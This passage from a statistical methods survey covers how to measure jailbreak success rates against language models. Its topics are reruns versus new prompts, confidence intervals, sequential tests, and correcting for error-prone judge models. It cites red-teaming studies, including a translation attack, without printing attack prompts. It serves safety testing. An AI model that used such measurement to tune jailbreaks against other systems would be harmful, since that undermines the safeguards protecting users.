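Going from ten reruns per prompt to 100 adds 9,000 attempts but barely reduces the standard error. With 100 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 2.0 points however many reruns the tester makes, because the estimate still depends on which prompts were chosen.

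How much reruns help depends on how p varies across prompts. Model A from the earlier sections has a p of 2% on every prompt, so Var(p) is zero and a rerun improves precision as much as a new prompt. Model B always complies with 2% of prompts and never with the others, so reruns add nothing to the precision of its mean rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in between, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

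Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove rerun noise. In a true-or-false test with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, switching to temperature 0 turns each p into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

**Estimating the two parts.** A pilot with at least two reruns per prompt is enough to estimate both parts of the variance. If p̂ᵢ is the observed rate on prompt i, Wang's estimators for yes-or-no verdicts come to

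within prompts = average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × n/(n − 1)

between prompts = variance of p̂ᵢ − (within prompts)/n.

The subtraction matters because the observed rates vary even if every prompt has the same p. In that case, ten reruns per prompt would give model A's observed rates a standard deviation of about 4.4 points by chance alone. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. The uncorrected estimate of how much the gap between two models varied from problem to problem was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

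The within-prompt figure also gives a rough check on independence. If runs are independent, the averages of separate passes should have a standard deviation of √(E(p(1 − p))/m), which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 prompts in the example. A much larger standard deviation suggests that something affected whole passes at once, such as a model update. With only ten passes, the observed standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so a small excess is little evidence of dependence.

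### Why 1,000 attempts may not count as 1,000

Pooling the results is an easy mistake to make, and it understates the standard error. A tester who runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 verdicts. Putting them into the usual formula for a proportion, √(μ(1 − μ)/N) with N = 1,000, gives a standard error of 0.95 points, the same as for 1,000 separate prompts. The correct figure is 2.1 points, so the 1,000 attempts are only as informative as single attempts at 200 prompts.

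This also makes the confidence interval too narrow. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test. The pooled interval in this example would contain it only about 62% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to average each prompt's reruns and treat the m averages as the data. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by √m. It includes both sources of variation, so the tester doesn't need to estimate them separately.

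A clustered standard error does the same job when prompts have different numbers of reruns or when prompts are related to each other. It starts from the pooled formula and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² = SE²(pooled) + (1/N²) Σ (x − x̄)(x′ − x̄).

Here N is the total number of results, x̄ is their mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results x and x′ within a group. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

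A group can contain more than one prompt. If a test includes five paraphrases of each harmful request, the paraphrases will probably tend to succeed or fail together, so they should be grouped by request. Beyer and colleagues note that jailbreak sets are often repetitive, and 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates may provide far less information than 1,000 independent ones. Miller found that grouping questions about the same passage of text made the standard error three times as large on one reading test, but only 10% larger on another. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites the threefold figure as if it applied to repeated answers to one question. Miller measured it on related questions, so it doesn't show how much reruns matter.

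The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should also treat each prompt and its reruns as a unit. With 100 prompts and ten reruns, the tester draws 100 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and takes all ten verdicts for each one. The tester then calculates the success rate, repeats the process 10,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the confidence interval. Resampling the 1,000 verdicts individually would produce the 0.95 again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to avoid this problem, and cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. For a simple average the bootstrap has no advantage over the formula, but it also works for ASR@k.

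Neither method is reliable with few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions. Even in the simplest case, with 100 unrelated questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions and little data, ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the true value less often than they should. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate reached the right coverage, although the simulated data came from the same kind of model, which favors it. With only a few dozen prompts, the Bayesian model is probably still the better choice.

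### Test prompts or all prompts like them

So far, the aim has been to estimate a success rate for the whole pool of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls the equivalent for ordinary tests generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test. If only those questions matter, Var(p) drops out of the formula. In the example with 100 prompts and ten reruns, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 0.71 points. The pooled figure of 0.95 is therefore too small for the success rate over the whole pool and too large for the rate on those 100 prompts.

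A developer checking whether a patch fixed 100 known jailbreaks can use the smaller figure, but a claim about harmful requests in general needs the larger one. Even the larger figure is optimistic, because people write or select test prompts instead of drawing them at random from what attackers send.

Wang criticizes evaluators who run the same test several times and report only the variation between runs. That variation measures how much the result would change with new answers to the same questions, but not how much it would change with new questions.

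Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a model's overall ability and the difficulty of each question together. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, these often give more precise results than simple averages but rely on more assumptions. They also separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the first, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question. A standard mixed model may fit jailbreak data poorly if many prompts never succeed and a few always do, since it usually assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve.

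### Comparing two models on the same prompts

To compare two models, or one model before and after a patch, a tester should run both on the same prompts and take the difference in success rate on each prompt. With m prompts, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √m. This paired comparison is more precise when the same prompts tend to be hard or easy for both models, because the shared difficulty cancels out.

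Suppose each model has the mean and spread used above, and their p values have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. With 100 prompts per model, the standard errors of the difference are:

| Reruns of each prompt | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

Reruns help much more in the paired design because pairing removes most of the variation between prompts, so rerun noise makes up a larger share of the variation that remains.

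Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring about 50%, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needed a difference of 11 points to reach statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowered that to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain for jailbreaks could be smaller, especially if most prompts have p close to 0 or 1.

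Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

m = 7.85 × [Var(p_A − p_B) + E(p_A(1 − p_A))/n + E(p_B(1 − p_B))/n] / δ²

prompts. In the example, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 365 prompts with one attempt each, or 82 prompts with ten. The first design uses fewer than half as many attempts, but a tester with only 100 suitable prompts would have to choose the second.

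### When reruns are worth more than prompts

For a fixed number of attempts, using a new prompt each time gives the most precise estimate of the mean success rate. But good prompts are often scarce, because someone has to write each one and check that it really is harmful. Beyer and colleagues found that jailbreak sets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40.

If preparing a prompt costs as much as c attempts, the cheapest number of reruns for a given precision is roughly

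n = √(c × E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p)).

With the variances used above, this gives about 11 reruns per prompt when a new prompt uses as much of the budget as 100 attempts, and three or four when it uses as much as ten.

Reruns are also the only way to learn about a particular prompt. If a developer wants to know which of 100 jailbreaks are most dangerous, testing 900 other jailbreaks won't help. For a prompt that succeeds 10% of the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 9.5 percentage points after ten attempts and 3 points after 100.

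A more basic reason that ASR@k needs reruns is that a tester with only one attempt per prompt can't distinguish models A and B by any analysis. With two attempts per prompt, the tester can also estimate the average of p², which is enough to calculate Var(p). In general, n attempts per prompt let the tester estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ contains powers of p up to pᵏ, which is why the unbiased estimator of ASR@k needs n to be at least k.

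An assumption about how p varies can replace some reruns. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to the results from all tasks at once. With ten trials per task, the average error in the all-of-60 rate was 4.9 percentage points with this method and 12.0 with each task's raw success rate. When k was no larger than the number of trials, raw rates did better on two of the three sets of tasks. The tasks tested ability, so the gain may not carry over to jailbreaks.

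A tester who wants both the mean rate and ASR@100 can split the budget. Instead of running 100 prompts 100 times each, a tester with 10,000 attempts could first run 1,000 prompts twice each and then give 80 of them another 100 attempts. In the example, the 2,000 first-stage attempts alone reduce the standard error of the mean rate from 2.0 points to 0.8, while the largest possible standard error for ASR@100 rises only from 5.0 points to 5.6. The tester should choose the 80 prompts at random, since choosing those that succeeded in the first stage would make the ASR@100 estimate too high.

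## What a small number of reruns can establish

Suppose a tester runs one jailbreak prompt ten times and it succeeds three times. The observed success rate is 30%, but a prompt with a true success rate p of 15% and one with a p of 50% would each produce exactly three successes in about one in eight such tests. A developer who wants to estimate this prompt's p has only the ten verdicts, and needs a confidence interval to see which values are consistent with them.

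### Four intervals for one prompt

Suppose n independent runs give c successes, so the observed rate is p̂ = c/n. The textbook formula is the Wald interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where the square root is the standard error. For 3/10 it runs from 2% to 58%. Because the formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, it breaks down when that rate is 0 or 1. At 0/10 the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and seems to prove that the prompt never works. At 1/10 the lower limit is −9%. The bootstrap has the same weakness at 0/10, since resampling ten failures can only give more failures.

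The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

At 0/n the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 28% for ten runs.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. For c observed successes, its upper limit is the success rate p at which c or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the p at which c or more would. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) explains, this guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true p, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary.

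The beta-binomial interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, usually that every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. With that prior, after c successes and n − c failures, p has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Given the prior, a tester can say that p has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which can't be said of the other three intervals.

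| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 0/10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1/10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 2/10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% | 6% to 52% |
| 3/10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6/10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
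| 30/100 | 21% to 39% | 22% to 40% | 21% to 40% | 22% to 40% |

After zero successes, only the upper limit on the success rate matters, so a tester can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at that end. For zero successes in five attempts, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, which is about 45%. Five refusals in a row are therefore consistent with a jailbreak that works almost half the time.

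For a given number of runs, the interval depends only on the number of successes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robot-training paper with ten trials per result, could therefore print the eleven possible Wilson intervals just once. Narrow intervals require many runs. When the success rate is near 50%, it takes about 90 runs to get within 10 percentage points either way and about 380 to get within 5.

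### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods in the simulations mentioned earlier. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely, especially in the smaller datasets. The Wilson and beta-binomial intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

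Zero-width intervals explain much of the Wald interval's failure. When p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so half of all datasets of size 3 are 0/3 or 3/3. In those datasets the Wald interval has zero width and always misses the true rate. This happens in 18% of datasets of size 10 and 2% of datasets of size 100. That 2% accounts for most of the gap between the intended 95% coverage and the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues measured at size 100.

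The even spread also favors the beta-binomial interval, because it matches the prior exactly. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other spreads and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than Wald intervals.

Jailbreak testers often deal with low values of p, where coverage averaged over all rates can mislead. For a prompt with a p of 5% and ten runs, the Wald interval contains the true value only 40% of the time, since 60% of such tests produce no successes. The Wilson and beta-binomial intervals contain it 91% of the time, and Clopper–Pearson 99%. Testers who must avoid overstating a prompt's safety have good reason to accept Clopper–Pearson's wider interval, but Wilson is fine for most other purposes.

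Two more recent papers also favor the Wilson interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for as few as three runs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated true rates from 2% to 98%, chose Wilson for yes-or-no data, and advised against the bootstrap below 100 data points. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 data points, which seems too strict for a single prompt. If a jailbreak fails in all five runs, the interval is 0% to 43%. That is nearly useless as an estimate, but it may stop someone from treating 0/5 as proof that the jailbreak no longer works.

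### The chance of catching a jailbreak that rarely works

A prompt that succeeds with probability p on each run succeeds at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the ASR@k formula for a single prompt, except that n counts the tester's reruns instead of the attacker's attempts.

| True p | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
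| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | >99.9% | 5 |

Five reruns will usually expose a jailbreak that works half the time, but they have a 77% chance of missing one that works 5% of the time. The last column is roughly 3 divided by p, so when p is ten times smaller, detecting the jailbreak takes about ten times as many runs.

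The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on p when no run succeeds. With 59 runs, the one-sided 95% bound is 5%. This bound applies only to the prompt the tester ran. Zero successes across a large set of different prompts bound only the average p of those prompts.

### Did the patch help?

Suppose a prompt succeeds in six of ten runs before a patch and in two of ten afterwards. Fisher's exact test treats the total of eight successes in 20 runs as fixed. If the patch changed nothing, every way of placing those successes among the runs is equally likely. Of the 125,970 ways, 10,695 (8.5%) put six or more successes before the patch. Counting results that are just as lopsided in the other direction doubles this, giving a p-value of about 0.17. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop from 60% to 20% could be luck.

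A drop from 3/10 successes before a patch to 0/10 after it has a p-value of about 0.21, even though the jailbreak appears to have stopped working. With no successes in ten runs after the patch, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the prompt succeeded in at least five of the ten runs before it.

A test this small misses most real improvements, so a high p-value doesn't show that the patch failed. If a patch cut p from 60% to 20%, ten runs of each version would give a p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 30 runs of each. With 20 runs of each, the same observed rates (12/20 and 4/20) give a p-value of about 0.02.

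Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples. They cite a 1969 result that it matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one assuming that the first version always succeeds and the other that the second never does. They recommend giving each version a uniform prior, drawing many random values from the two resulting beta distributions, and comparing the draws. If successes drop from 6/10 to 2/10, this gives a 96% probability that p fell, and a drop from 3/10 to 0/10 gives 95%.

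Those figures look far more encouraging than the p-values of 0.17 and 0.21, but they measure something different. A p-value of 0.17 is the chance of a gap at least this large if the patch did nothing, not the chance that the patch did nothing. The 96% also depends on priors that treat the two versions as unrelated, which makes a large change plausible from the start. A developer whose patches usually change little should be less than 96% confident. Even at 96%, a two-sided 95% interval for the difference would include zero, because excluding zero requires a probability of at least 97.5%, so the Bayesian method doesn't settle whether the patch worked either.

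Selection can make a useless patch look effective. Suppose each of 100 jailbreak prompts has a 30% chance of success on any run, and a developer runs each ten times and patches the model against those that succeed six times or more. About five prompts will qualify by luck. On the next test they will average three successes in ten even if the patch did nothing, which looks like a large improvement. The developer can avoid this error by discarding the runs used to choose the prompts and comparing the old and new versions on fresh runs, side by side.

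### When to stop

These calculations assume that the tester fixed n in advance. Testers often stop when they see the result they were looking for, which biases the estimate.

If a tester runs a prompt until it first succeeds, on run N, and reports a success rate of 1/N, the reported rate averages p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true rate. A true rate of 10% would be reported as 26% on average. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) makes a related criticism of attack research, that accepting a jailbreak prompt at its first success admits prompts that succeeded only by luck.

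Stopping at the first refusal biases the estimate downward. A jailbreak that works 60% of the time will appear, on average, to work 39% of the time. The model will also refuse at least once in three runs 78% of the time, so a developer who runs a patched prompt up to three times and marks it as fixed if the model refuses once will approve most patches that did nothing.

A tester who reruns a prompt until it has succeeded c times can still get an unbiased estimate of the success rate. The tester fixes c in advance at two or more and reports (c − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. If c is 3 and the third success comes on run 21, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%, rather than 3/21.

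Stopping at the first success doesn't change ASR@k, because further attempts can't affect whether a prompt has succeeded at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* allows for early stopping in its definition of the rate and recommends that papers report their stopping rules. However, a log that ends at the first success is a poor basis for estimating p.

Repeatedly checking for significance raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks ten times at evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for a single check.

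A sequential test sets its limits so that the tester can safely check the results after every run. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable value of p, say 10% and 20%. Each success adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to a running score, and each failure adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. The tester rejects the prompt if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and accepts it if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing a p of 20% to about 10%. Starting from zero, five successes or 20 failures in a row would end the test.

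*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes this test for checking whether an AI agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. The calculation is the same, with passes in place of refusals. The paper estimates that a comparable test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the pass rate hasn't changed and 34 if it has dropped. The 34 looks like a mistake, since the standard approximation gives about 54 in both cases. Even at 54, the sequential test needs only about half as many runs as the fixed one.

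A sequential test gives a decision, but the success rate observed when it stops is biased. Testers who want a range for p can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run. In 95% of tests, every interval in the sequence contains p. One simple version keeps every p for which the probability of exactly c successes in n runs is above 0.05/(n + 1). After 3 successes in 10 runs, this interval is 4% to 73%, while the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. After 30 successes in 100 runs, it is 17% to 46%, while the Wilson interval is 22% to 40%. The intervals are wider because they stay valid whenever the tester stops. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop sampling a prompt once the whole interval lies on one side of a tolerated error rate.

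### Flip rates and majority labels

Advice to run each prompt three or five times is often meant for a goal other than estimating p. Larsen's study, described earlier, is an example. It tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changed across the five runs.

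| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A flip doesn't always involve a dangerous answer. Over 20 runs of each prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, but 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, where it is often unclear whether an answer is harmful. Flip rates, like ASR@k, grow with the number of runs. Five runs would show a flip in only about 23% of prompts with a p of 5%.

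Larsen then treated the most common of each prompt's 20 labels on Llama 3.1 8B as correct and measured how often a smaller sample gave the same label. One response matched 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1%, and ten matched 97.8%. With temperature fixed, one response matched the majority label of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when mixing temperatures.

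That advice is for finding the majority label, which reveals little about p. With only two labels, "refusal" is the majority label for every p below 50%. If p is 2%, a single run matches the majority 98% of the time, and every one of those runs misses the jailbreak. If p is 20%, three runs give the right majority 90% of the time, but 51% of such tests contain no success. Three runs can only yield an estimate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Larsen's numbers are enough for someone who wants to know whether a model usually refuses a request, but not for estimating the risk from an attacker, who needs only one success.

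The agreement figures are also somewhat too high, because Larsen drew the small samples from the same responses that determined the majority. If a prompt succeeds exactly half the time, neither outcome is the true majority, but a single response would still match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time.

Larsen's estimate of how quickly an attacker succeeds has a selection problem. An attacker would need a median of two queries, but that figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once. A prompt with a 1% chance of full compliance per run had only an 18% chance of producing it in 20 runs, so the median mostly describes combinations with higher success rates.

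### Do a few runs underestimate risk?

Several papers from 2026 argue that testing each prompt only a few times makes models look safer than they are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows the idea of stress tests from electronics and reruns identical prompts up to 100 times. It concludes that shallow evaluation "systematically underestimates operational risk".

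The observed success rate, c/n, has an expected value of p for every n, including n = 1, but the most likely result can be far from p. If p is 5% and the tester does three runs, the tester sees no success 86% of the time and underestimates the rate as 0%. The other 14% of the time, the tester overestimates it as 33% or more. Over many such tests, the reported rates would average about 5%.

Over many prompts, the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Broadwater's longer paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), acknowledges that the average failure rate is already above zero with one run per prompt, and makes the weaker claim that shallow evaluation "can" understate risk. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, which shrinking random error can explain without any bias.

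More runs uncover more prompts that sometimes fail. In Broadwater's first paper, three runs of each prompt on four models gave a mean failure rate of 14.4%, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. If every combination had a failure probability of 14.4%, only 63% would have had no failures, so the failures must have been concentrated in a minority. The share with no failures cannot rise as runs are added, because it is 1 − ASR@k. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also found that vulnerability rose with the number of responses, but this follows from their counting a prompt as vulnerable if any response was harmful. They suggest that about three responses reveal most of the vulnerability, but they tested at most five, which is too few to reveal most prompts with a p of a few percent.

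In the longer paper's most striking comparison, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety with three runs per prompt, but failed 19.5% of the time with 100 runs of the same prompts. Part of the gap comes from scoring. A response that neither refused nor gave clearly harmful help earned half a point in the first test but counted as a full failure in the second. Applying the first test's scoring to the labels from the 100 runs gives about 0.88. Using only three runs wouldn't be expected to raise that to 0.978, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too.

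*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The stricter judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success on half of the requests. These results are compatible, because the first gives a one-sided upper bound of about 6% on the mean success rate and the second requires a mean of at least 0.7%. Publishing the number of successes for each request would have narrowed that range considerably without more runs.

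## Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

The intervals in the previous section measure how often the judge returns a harmful verdict, which isn't quite how often the jailbreak works. Two rates describe the judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If a share α of all responses are real successes, then

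observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose the true rate α is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%. Of 100,000 responses, 100 are real successes, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. The observed rate is therefore 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. The judge classifies 99% of all responses correctly, but 92% of the responses it flags are harmless.

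Solving the equation for α gives

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With these error rates, the judge overstates true rates below about 9%, because false positives outnumber missed successes, and understates higher ones.

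A developer who only needs a pass or fail result can correct the limit instead of the observed rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by putting the highest acceptable true rate into the first formula. If that rate is 1%, the observed rate must be below 1.89%, with some allowance for chance.

### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Testers don't know the TPR and FPR exactly. They estimate them by having people label some responses and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

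[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here q is the observed rate, N is the number of responses the judge scored, and h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labeled. The first term assumes independent responses, so a tester who runs each prompt several times should replace it with the square of the clustered standard error described earlier.

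Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 independent responses. In the hand-labeled set, it flags 45 of 50 harmful responses and 2 of 200 harmless ones, so the estimated TPR is 90%, the estimated FPR is 1%, and the corrected rate is 4.5%.

| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Corrected, treating TPR and FPR as exact | 4.0% to 5.0% |
| Corrected, with uncertainty in TPR and FPR | 2.9% to 6.1% |
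| The same, with Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment | 2.1% to 6.0% |

About 84% of the variance in the third row comes from the FPR, which is estimated from 200 hand-labeled harmless responses, two of which the judge got wrong. Labeling more harmless responses would narrow the interval, but judging another 10,000 responses would barely change it. The adjustment in the last row adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each of the two hand-labeled groups, because the plain formula is unreliable when there are so few mistakes.

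Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval in simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 labels and a much worse judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.

The correction is unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes harmful from harmless responses. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the estimate becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by it. If the TPR is 57% and the FPR is 43%, any error in the observed rate becomes about seven times as large.

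Correction is also difficult when successes are rare. To estimate an FPR of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless responses. If the true success rate were 0.1%, that uncertainty would still be as large as the rate itself. The corrected rate can also be negative, in which case testers usually report zero. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with one based on the human labels alone. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a random sample of responses to label, their formula implies that the labels alone are more precise when the true rate is below about 1.4%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would require roughly 13 times as many labels to be equally precise. Testers can still use the judge at such low rates to find responses that people should check.

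### False positives over many attempts

Suppose a target model always refuses harmful requests, and the judge has an FPR of 1%. The observed success rate on single attempts is 1%. With 100 attempts at each request, the chance of at least one false flag per request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the observed ASR@100 is about 63% when the true value is 0.

Applying the correction formula to that 63% makes the error worse. The result is (63% − 1%) / 89%, or about 70%, because the formula uses the 1% FPR for one response, while the FPR for a whole request is 63%. In general, the judge flags an attempt at request i with probability rᵢ = TPR·pᵢ + FPR·(1 − pᵢ), and the observed ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵏ over all requests. The all-of-k rate is instead sensitive to false negatives, since one missed success makes the whole request count as a failure. With a TPR of 90%, a jailbreak that always works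 is judged harmful on all ten attempts only 35% of the time.

With 10,000 responses per request, as in the counts of Angell and colleagues, a judge with an FPR of 0.01% would falsely flag 63% of requests. But in their data the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if its FPR was the same for every request, it was at most about 0.002% on that model. If the same FPR applied to Llama-3.1-8B, false positives could account for only about six points of that model's 74.0%. The FPR may well differ between models, though, and nobody has published hand checks of the Llama hits that would show how many are false.

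These calculations also assume that false positives occur at random. A judge may instead get the same few requests wrong every time and all the others right. If those requests make up 1% of the total, the average FPR is still 1%, but ASR@100 is overstated by only one percentage point.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the judge can matter in practice. In the experiment described earlier, Llama 2 7B answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on who or what was judging:

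| Judge | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Small classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Testing a judge on a few dozen single responses is a poor way to predict how it will perform on ASR@100. Keyword matching, for example, flags any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, including incoherent text. Given a single response to each of the same 50 requests, it had flagged none. But a judge that wrongly flagged about 4% of responses would have about a one in eight chance of producing that result, and an even chance of flagging all 50 requests within 100 attempts.

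The gap between 50% and 42% is only four requests, and a false positive rate of about 0.15% would explain it. But the manual figure is a weak standard, because the reviewer had no written criteria and called the estimate informal.

In the same paper, the gap was even larger for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching as the judge and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. Of 50 final responses from the model Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

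### How many flagged responses are real

Two groups have hand-checked responses that StrongREJECT's judge model had flagged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. By their counts, only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. They also ran four other judges on a balanced subset of these responses, and their accuracy was often close to 50%.

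That is alarming, but it doesn't mean that judges guess at random on ordinary responses. One judge had already flagged every response in the set, so the set left out the easy refusals and overrepresented difficult cases. Since nobody labeled the unflagged responses, we can't calculate the TPR or FPR of StrongREJECT's judge from this study.

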